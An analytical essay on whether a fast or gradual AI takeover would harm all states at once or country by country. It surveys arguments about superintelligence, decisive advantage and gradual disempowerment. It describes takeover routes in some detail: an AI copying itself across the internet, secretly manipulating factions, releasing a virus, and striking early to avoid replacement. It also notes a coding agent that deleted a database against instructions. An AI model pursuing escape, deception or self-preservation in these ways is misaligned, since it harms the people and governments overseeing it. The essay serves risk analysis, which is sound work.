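# How the speed of an AI takeover shapes the distribution of harm across states

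## What is an AI takeover, and what does its speed refer to?

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals people do not share make the most important decisions about the future. This has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it could. People who take the possibility seriously tend to picture it in one of two ways.

Some imagine a single AI system that becomes far more capable than its makers within weeks, escapes their control and overpowers every government before any can organise a response. Bolivia and Finland lose their say over the future in the same month as the United States and China. Others imagine a few countries that hand control of more and more of their companies, ministries and armed forces to AI systems, until after some years nobody there can take any of it back. Governments elsewhere that moved more slowly still function, can see what went wrong and have years to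 act on it.

The difference matters to any government with a rival. There is little point in asking who would come off worse if every state falls together, but if the harm arrives country by country, a government may come to believe that its rival would suffer more.

### Loss of control is broader than takeover

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down important AI systems. It can happen suddenly or gradually, and it is not always a takeover, because a system that nobody can shut down does not necessarily control anything else.

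Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, limits the term to cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it much more broadly, as any case of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

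The choice of definition affects which incidents count as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding system that wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. That plausibly counts as loss of control under the European wording, but not under the stricter definitions, because regaining control was simple. Only the stricter definitions are relevant to harm on the scale of whole countries.

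Loss of control is active when AI systems work against the people overseeing them, and passive when people stop overseeing them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions among the reasons people stop. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also includes cases in which AI systems slowly gather economic, cultural and governmental influence. Active loss of control could be slow too, since a system could work against its overseers over years.

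The concept of loss of control allows for one country to lose control while another keeps it, although the phrase "humanity loses control" makes this sound odd. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, control always belongs to a particular group at a particular level, so one group can have it when another has lost it. They add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. A government that can no longer supply electricity or pay its soldiers has lost control in this sense, even if no AI is giving orders. Regional loss of control is the case in which one country or group of countries loses control while governments elsewhere still function. The definition makes this case coherent but doesn't establish that it could happen.

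Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder, a state or an AI, overpower everyone else. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which refers to "complete world domination". Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

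Sotala relaxes both steps of the common argument that superintelligence leads to a decisive advantage, which in turn leads to takeover. An AI would only need to beat humans at the skills a takeover requires, and the obvious candidates are cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation. It might also act with less than a decisive advantage, perhaps because it expects a competing AI to move first. Sotala calls this weaker position a major strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. It leaves more room for differences between countries. An AI with a decisive advantage can by definition defeat every state, while one with only a major advantage may do terrible damage and still lose, and the definition doesn't specify where most of that damage falls.

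### Three speeds

A "fast" takeover can mean that AI abilities grow quickly, that control passes quickly from humans to AI, or that people come to harm quickly afterwards. Writers often conflate these, partly because all three happen quickly in the best-known stories, but one can be fast while another is slow.

If control passes to AI mainly because people delegate their work to it, a takeover could take a decade even if abilities leap ahead in a few months. The blog post *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point at which AI actually does half of them. During this gap, companies have to release the system, get it past regulators and fit it to each use. The post gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. These are one writer's odds, and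 they concern employment. An AI that takes power by hacking or deceit does not have to wait for companies to adopt it.

The reverse can also happen, with a long build-up and an abrupt end. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. One very large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. The leading American share indices plunged, wiping out almost $1 trillion in value, and rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Chin classifies this as gradual loss of control, which is reasonable because the market had taken years to move to automated trading, though the crash itself was fast. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the literature on "accumulative" loss of control, where threats and weaknesses build up until some event triggers the loss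 of control.

People can also lose control before they are harmed. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. One of his examples is a superhuman AI still confined to its laboratory, when nobody knows how to give it safe goals and other developers are about to build and release their own. The outcome is already settled at that point, though the actual conquest might take years.

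Chin uses Chile as an example of a human takeover. On 11 September 1973, the armed forces overthrew the elected government of Salvador Allende. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. We can't infer from a human coup how an AI would behave, but Chile shows that harm can continue for years after a sudden seizure of power.

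All three speeds differ in a fictional scenario known as the "flash economy". Several AI systems become superintelligent over a few months, and they provide free housing and food in their first year in charge of production. Human resistance is hopeless by the second year, and the systems later use up the land, water and air that people need to live.

For governments, the relevant speed is how quickly control passes to AI, because this determines how long they have to respond. A fast takeover takes days to months, too little time for governments to react. In a gradual loss of control, human influence shrinks over years as AI systems take over work and decisions, with no single moment of seizure. Neither term refers to how quickly the AI became intelligent.

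### Where geography goes missing

A taxonomy from 2021 sorts seven prominent takeover scenarios by three variables:

- **Speed.** Do AI abilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest?
- **One AI or many.** Does a single system take over, or a whole population of them?
- **Kind of misalignment.** How did the goals go wrong? In outer misalignment, developers train the system on a poor stand-in for what they want, such as fewer *reported* crimes when they want fewer crimes. In inner misalignment, the system picks up some other goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown.

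In this taxonomy, "speed" refers only to how fast AI abilities grow. One of the slow scenarios ends with a single AI pulling ahead of the rest and defeating all opposition, and that final stage could be quick. The taxonomy also lists secondary variables, including competitive pressure, the point at which the takeover becomes irreversible, and how similar the AI systems are to one another. It does not cover which countries lose control or in what order.

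Other schemes also leave out geography. Chin compares sudden and gradual loss of control along seven dimensions. The closest to geography is "reach", meaning whether the consequences stay mostly with those directly involved or spill over onto third parties. Chin labels both kinds of loss of control "internalized". This is strange, because the example of sudden loss of control ends in human extinction, which would include people in countries with no AI industry of their own. Those countries would surely count themselves third parties.

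Existing scenarios are poor evidence about how harm would vary from state to state, and few people have written scenarios with that question in mind. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They note that most of the literature takes the United States as the default location, and they assumed the same when a scenario's location was unclear. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, in which case harm would differ between countries only in timing, if at all.

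### Measuring the distribution of harm

The distribution of harm across states means how much each state loses, when, and whether it can recover, all of which one could in principle measure.

The amount of harm should be measured country by country because a world total hides how the harm is distributed. Suppose an AI disaster destroys 10% of world output. Every country might lose 10%, or one country that produces a quarter of the world's output might lose 40% of its own while the rest lose nothing. The total is the same, but the politics would be very different. Money is also an incomplete measure. Stix and colleagues use economic cost, which is sensible for blackouts and pandemics, but it would miss the harm to a country that stays rich but no longer governs itself.

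The speed of a takeover directly limits how far apart in time countries can lose control. If a takeover lasts three weeks, no country can lose control more than three weeks after another. A ten-year takeover allows a gap of up to ten years between the first country and the last, but the gap could be much shorter, since all of them might lose control in the final month. This limit applies only to countries that lose control, and only to the date on which they lose it. Even after a fast worldwide takeover, the harm could reach some populations years before others.

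Recovery is the hardest of the three to judge in advance. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a framework on the difference between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. Governments can plan a response to the costly cases but can only try to prevent the impossible ones. Stix and colleagues use a similar concept, "persistence", which is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it is under way. However, they use the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity, so a brief disaster and a lasting one of equal cost look the same on their graph. Neither scheme accounts for who is left to help. A country that loses control alone has neighbours with working governments, which it would not have if every country lost control at once. Those neighbours' help may or may not be welcome. Gruetzemacher expects that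 dealing with an entrenched system would take either coordination between states or violations of one another's sovereignty.

Crossing the speed of the takeover with its geographical extent gives four cases.

| | Worldwide | Regional |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast (days to months)** | AI systems overpower every government before any can respond. | One country loses control within days or weeks, while governments elsewhere still function. |
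| **Slow (years)** | All states hand over work and decisions at a similar pace, and none can take them back. | Some states lose control years before others, who have time to watch and change course. |

The two pictures at the start paired fast with worldwide and slow with regional, but each pairing needs an argument because the other combinations are also coherent. Chile's government fell abruptly in 1973 while its neighbours' governments did not, which is a human example of the fast and regional pattern. A takeover could also be slow and worldwide if competition pushed every state to delegate decisions to AI at about the same rate. AI use is currently very uneven, with adoption above 50% in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and below 10% in many lower-income economies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is only weak evidence for regional differences in a takeover,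 because adults using chatbots is very different from ministries handing over decisions.

A case can also move from one cell to another. Gruetzemacher observes that an incident may occur in a single state while the system's entrenchment is global. A loss of control that seems confined to one country in the first month may turn out to be the first stage of a global loss of control.

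## Would a fast takeover strike every state at once, and how likely is such speed?

The expectation that a fast takeover would hit every country at once comes from an argument about a single superintelligent system. Nick Bostrom set out the standard version in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a starker one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both books concern humanity as a whole, so readers have to work out what the argument implies for particular states. It gives stronger reason to think that every state would eventually fall than that they would all fall in the same week. AI progress sped up in 2026, but that alone doesn't show how quickly a takeover would happen.

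### How one system could end up in charge

The argument starts with AI doing AI research. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, gives the model behind it:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. As long as humans supply the effort, progress depends on how many good researchers there are and how long they work. Once the AI does much of the work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.

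Suppose the AI supplies all the effort, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant. The AI's ability then grows exponentially, doubling at equal intervals. If improvements also become easier to find, each doubling takes less time than the last. If they become harder fast enough, growth slows no matter how intelligent the AI is. The formula therefore does not determine the speed. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's case for a faster transition weak, partly because some of his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as spare hardware, are gains that a developer can make only once.

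A "takeoff" is AI's growth from roughly human level to superintelligence. As Robin Hanson recounts on his blog Overcoming Bias, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. A moderate takeoff of two years could still end in a takeover completed in a few days.

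The next step is for one system to pull far ahead of the others. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of its followers (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). If a takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is three months behind, the leader finishes before the runner-up has started. A longer takeoff can also leave a wide gap. If ability doubles every month and a rival is six months behind on the same path, the leader is 64 times as capable.

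Bostrom argues that a big enough gap gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to become the only power that matters. He also thinks an AI would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. A commenter on Grace's post illustrates this with the early American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States would probably have refused a 50/50 gamble between world domination and destruction, but an AI that does not mind risk might accept it.

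Yudkowsky and Soares expect sufficiently smart AI systems to develop goals that conflict with ours. If humanity fought a superintelligence, they write, "The contest wouldn't even be close." The AI would not need to hate anyone. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the most likely outcome as an AI that consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipes out humanity in the process. People would also be in its way before then, because they could switch it off or build a competitor. An AI that can overpower every government has no reason to stop at a border.

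Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputes the step in which one system pulls far ahead. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, he points out that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. But a developer with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same output, so the objection weakens as the leading developers' budgets grow.

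AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes a similar objection, that rivals would buy or steal the leader's technology and form coalitions against it. As its title indicates, the post still considers a decisive advantage possible. One reason to doubt the objection is that a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. At ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. Rivals could shrink that lead through theft, but they would also have to work at the new speed.

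*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* treats a takeoff of days or even hours as critical to Bostrom's conclusion, because existing institutions would then have no time to interfere. This seems too strict. The gap between the leader and the runner-up depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start, so a takeoff of four months would be fast enough if the runner-up were a year behind and nobody intervened. The critique is right about intervention, however, because four months is long enough for a government to send in the police.

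### Reach, motive and refuge

Suppose that one system does gain a decisive advantage. The claim that all states would fall at once then needs three premises:

- The AI can reach every country.
- It has a reason to.
- No refuge lasts.

A decisive advantage means being able to overpower everyone else, but it doesn't guarantee that every state is struck at once. A conqueror can defeat its opponents one after another, or leave some alone. In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader offers the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a decisive advantage, because a few hundred men defeated millions. Others reply that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and local allies. The Inca also did not fall all at once. Francisco Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa in 1532, but an Inca state held out in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572.

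#### Can it reach every country?

The digital reach of a fast takeover is the easier part to believe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet like a computer virus, or persuade people to leave it switched on. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send foreign governments its source code, engineering instructions and a promise of world domination. Rivalry between states would then help the AI, because a government that wanted to refuse the offer would have to worry that a rival might accept it.

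Physical reach is harder to establish. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, includes the sweeping premise that a superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on Earth. Chin observes that arguments for sudden loss of control typically leave out the concrete physical steps and present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. *Contra EY*, an online reply to Yudkowsky, argues that an AI would depend on "imperfect human hands" for physical research until it could build its own machines.

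Some defenders of the premise don't rely on exotic technology. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no smarter than humans could still win if their numbers and resources came to rival those of human civilisation. This is a plausible way for humans to lose, but it would require someone to build an enormous amount of hardware somewhere.

Others argue that our failure to think of a method is weak evidence that none exists. Rendall and colleagues compare humans speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that a takeover is impossible, but it doesn't support the claim that a takeover would strike every state at once. If we can't predict the method, we can't predict that it would work in Norway and Nigeria on the same day.

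A contagious disease is the obvious method that needs no factories or computers in the target country. Yudkowsky and Soares use one in their book's fictional scenario. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes it, a superintelligent AI releases a highly transmissible virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and expects humanity to turn to it for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this is only one possibility. The AI in this story gains power because people are ill and need its help, so hospitals, laboratories and governments must keep working for a time. An epidemic also reaches some places before others.

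#### Does it have a reason to?

An AI might attack people because they threaten it or because it wants their resources, and these motives would put different states at risk. The states that could threaten a superintelligence are those with nuclear weapons, large data centres, advanced chip factories or the ability to build a competing AI. An AI concerned only with threats would attack this handful of powerful states first and might not attack Bolivia, which has none of these capabilities, for a long time. An AI that wanted land, energy and minerals would eventually reach every country, but it would have no deadline for doing so.

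The blog Astral Codex Ten considers whether a takeover could leave some populations alone permanently by asking why Native American tribes still hold some land and rights in the United States after losing their wars with European settlers. It gives three reasons. Enough settlers came to object on ethical grounds. The tribes could still do enough damage that seizing their last resources wasn't worth it. And other minorities would fear being next if the government stripped Native Americans of their rights.

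According to the post, none of these is likely to protect humans reliably. A misaligned AI may have no ethical objection to killing people. Our ability to do damage would shrink as the AI's power grew, so deterrence would work for a while and then fail. The fear of being next protects people only if there are several powerful groups, and in the classic argument there is just one AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more dismissive. Their website compares hoping for survival to drinking poison in the hope that a brilliant doctor will find an unprecedented cure. The analogy conveys how unlikely they think survival is, but it adds no argument, so it won't convince anyone who doubts that the AI would want all of the Earth's resources.

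Even a state that the AI left alone could lose control. A commenter on Grace's post argues that a dominant AI would not need to eliminate other intelligent beings, as long as it could watch them and limit how powerful they became. A country in that position might keep its parliament, its harvests and most of its daily life, but have no say in anything the AI cared about. All states could therefore lose control in the same month, yet suffer to vastly different degrees.

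#### Could any refuge last?

A refuge has to survive the initial attack and whatever follows. An isolated island might survive a pandemic, but if the AI keeps growing and wants the island's resources, the island has only gained time. The premise is therefore fairly strong in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, where the AI uses up the Earth.

The premise that no refuge would last is much weaker if the AI stops growing. Chips fail, power stations need spare parts, and an AI that struck too early might destroy the industries that kept it running. A remote population, or a whole country that had kept its essential systems offline, could then outlast it. The premise therefore depends on the AI having secured its own supply of energy and machines before it attacks people.

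### Days, weeks and factories

A takeover that lasts two weeks would not strike every state at exactly the same time. One government might lose control on the third day and another on the eleventh. The usual argument is that governments couldn't do much with those eight days. In the COVID-19 pandemic, Italy did not impose a national lockdown until 9 March 2020, about ten weeks after China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that AI could force decisions on a much shorter timescale than human institutions are designed for.

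But some responses take only hours. A government can disconnect data centres, isolate military networks and close airports that quickly if it has decided beforehand who gives the order and what would trigger it. A few days' warning would be some help to a country with such a plan, if it could shut out that kind of attack, but very little help to a country that had to debate the measures first.

The objection about physical production is more serious. Although an AI can copy itself in minutes, it cannot build a chip factory that quickly, and it has to wait for any machines it needs that do not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

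An AI could wait in secret. People already run the world's factories, and it could pay, deceive or persuade them to make what it needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, also commenting under Grace's post, suggests that a takeover might look less like robots fighting humans than like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them or secretly manipulating events. On this view, the slow part happens before anyone notices and only the last part is fast. Governments would still face a fast takeover, because they would have only days or months to respond once they knew.

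The longer secret preparation takes, though, the more chances people have to discover it, and the necessary factories are in particular countries whose inspectors and intelligence services could find them. The war that Kokotajlo imagines would also hit some states harder than others, since the side without the AI's help would presumably lose first.

According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third matters most for speed. If weaker systems fail in public first, the world has time to prepare defences, and a later system would face much harder targets. Christiano wrote in 2014 that an AI might do well in an all-out conflict because the world was completely unprepared, but that he would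 be surprised if this were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

### How fast is AI improving?

The best recent measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

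"Twice as fast" covers a range of results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's models on its capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
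| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers is especially relevant to the single-superintelligence argument, which depends on one project pulling away from the rest. If Anthropic were accelerating more than its competitors, that would be some evidence of a widening gap. But METR suggests that the apparent difference may instead arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

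Outsiders cannot check much of the most important evidence. According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" and described this as withholding information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The tasks are also a limited guide to a takeover, because a well-specified task has a clear answer, whereas seizing power means dealing with opponents who hide things, change their plans and fight back. Despite fast progress, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low.

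A doubling of pace is also far below the speeds in the classic argument. It fits five years of expected progress into two and a half, whereas fitting ten years into one month would take a 120-fold acceleration. The doubling could still be an early stage of something much steeper, and METR saw nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that what he calls a "naive" extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But failing to find a bottleneck is weaker evidence than showing that none exists, particularly when so few people have seen the data.

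#### The forecasts

METR's estimate quickly changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, even the group member who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

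These forecasts rely on METR's result, so they should not count as separate confirmation of it. They have also changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their previous method had "huge weaknesses", and they adopted additional methods. Shifts of a year or more within a few months are a reason not to rely heavily on the latest date, even though revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice.

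Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked the group's past predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. This is compatible with their November claim that the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario, since total progress can be behind the scenario even when one of its causes is ahead.

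*AI 2027* is more useful here for its account of takeoff than for its dates. It describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in one year. At 65% of that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. So a group known for short timelines described a takeoff of one to two years, which Bostrom would call moderate. That is enough time for other governments to notice, unless the developer keeps its results secret.

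Christiano's views have attracted attention because he was long the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, he expected the world economy to double within four years before it doubled within one, so that people would see radical change coming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. This prediction covers only how soon a takeover could happen. One that began next summer could still take years to complete.

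Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half also thought technological progress had at least an even chance of becoming over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Many who expected such AI to arrive late still expected rapid change afterwards.

#### Algorithms and computing power

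Whether the acceleration can continue depends partly on what drives it. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. If so, better algorithms and training methods are a likely source. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and human research labour to slow, which would slow progress too unless AI systems doing research made up for it.

If algorithms matter most, a system could improve a great deal without new data centres, whose construction would otherwise slow it down and visibly warn others. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting. Algorithms are also easier to steal than chips, since they fit on a thumb drive, and this would help rivals catch up with the leader.

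### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around electricity, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, power grids and armies.

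Measured by revenue, AI adoption has been quick so far. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. This growth suggests that AI is spreading quickly in at least some sectors. It is much weaker evidence about the dangerous sectors, because a firm can pay for a coding assistant without putting an AI in charge of a power station.

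Slow adoption would also hinder an AI that seizes power without waiting for people to hand it over. An AI that starts out confined to a few data centres would have to take control of factories, drones and payment systems against resistance, whereas one that already runs them has most of what it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence converts so easily into power. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which suggests that part of this prediction may be wrong. Still, changing someone's opinion is different from persuading a general to surrender an army.

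### From fast progress to a fast takeover

Even if a company's best model went from its present level to superintelligence in three months, a fast takeover would not necessarily follow. The model would also need goals that conflict with ours and access to systems outside the laboratory, or a way to get that access. Its opponents would have to be much weaker, which is not guaranteed if they have strong AI of their own. Grace notes that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity combined and still lack a decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies of it. If every leading developer speeds up by the same amount, nobody gains a larger lead in calendar time.

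The speed of a takeover also depends on when the AI chooses to act. A system that expects to become more powerful each month has a reason to wait, since its chances improve as people come to rely on it. Superintelligence might then arrive within months and a takeover only years later. A system that expects its developer to replace it has a reason to act early, and might do so before it is strong enough to defeat every state. Such an attempt would be fast but unlikely to succeed equally everywhere.

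Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which AI abilities grow quickly and control changes hands without any sudden attack. It draws on a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which people give control of large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants nearly as capable as humans. The critical phase lasts three or four years. No single model leaps far ahead of the others, and the AIs need not "go rogue" at any particular moment, because people have been handing over control all along.

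## How would a gradual loss of control spread harm among states?

A gradual loss of control could harm states unevenly because some countries will hand over work and decisions to AI years before others. The best-known accounts focus on companies, workers and institutions in general and include only a few remarks on how countries would differ. Those remarks suggest that countries that adopt AI quickly would gain at first, and that cautious countries would be worse off for their caution long before anybody knew whether it had been wise. It is less clear how much these differences would matter if every state eventually lost control.

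### How people could lose control without a fight

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A police force, for example, can count complaints more easily than it can tell whether people are safe. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it helps most with goals that can be measured. Christiano expects institutions to rely on it more and more, until high scores no longer reflect what people wanted. The police would then hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers manipulated them into thinking that their money had affected the world.

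People would notice some of these problems and fix them for a while. Later, the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning, and millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals would oppose large attempts at reform. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. They would lose the ability to steer society long before their material comforts disappeared. His only remark on differences between countries is that some states may slow down but would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

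*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a harsher scenario called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another until together they can operate without input from anyone else.

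Workers lose their jobs first, with generous retirement packages, while consumers get plenty of cheap goods. Board members then lose the ability to tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Regulators can't make a legal case for harm when everything is so cheap. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, no one can stop the companies, because their facilities are too well defended and people depend on them too much for basic needs. As in the flash economy, people then run out of land, water and air.

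In one of Critch's three versions of the story, some governments loosen their rules to attract production web companies, and their exports, output and public services boom. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or stop mattering much. The permissive countries therefore gain first, but the story doesn't specify whether they also die first. That may depend partly on which resource runs short. All countries share one atmosphere, so a shortage of oxygen would reach them at about the same time, but a country full of automated factories would probably run short of land and fresh water before its neighbours.

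Both stories concern economies, but Jan Kulveit and others, who introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper, apply similar reasoning to culture and the state. People have some explicit control over these systems through voting and choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because the systems need them. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, so it can't ignore all of them for long. If AI does this work, elections may continue as before while people lose the influence that came from being needed. Losing influence in one system can also reduce it in the others, since companies that no longer need workers still have money to spend on shaping opinion and law.

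In one version of this process, described by Chin, people displaced from paid work eventually can't afford basic necessities. Governments would then have to provide much of the protection, and could do so by managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met. Denmark is better equipped to do this than a country with almost no welfare system. But the protection lasts only if a government keeps paying to support people it no longer needs.

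*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a less orderly, "accumulative" path, in which small disruptions build up to an irreversible collapse. In its imagined 2040, fake evidence has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack national power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new jobs have not appeared in large numbers.

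Kasirzadeh expects the economic benefits of AI to go disproportionately to those with the resources to adapt. If that is true between countries as well as within them, poor countries would suffer more during the build-up to a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's account, the early disruptions are local, but the final failures spread through the connections between systems. The countries most tightly connected to global networks could therefore collapse together, while a poor and isolated country might be hit less hard.

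### Why time makes the harm uneven

Suppose every country takes about ten years to go from heavy use of AI to being unable to take back control. A country that starts six years later then loses control six years later. Starting dates would surely differ, because countries already differ widely in how much they use AI. The delay also changes what each country gains and loses along the way.

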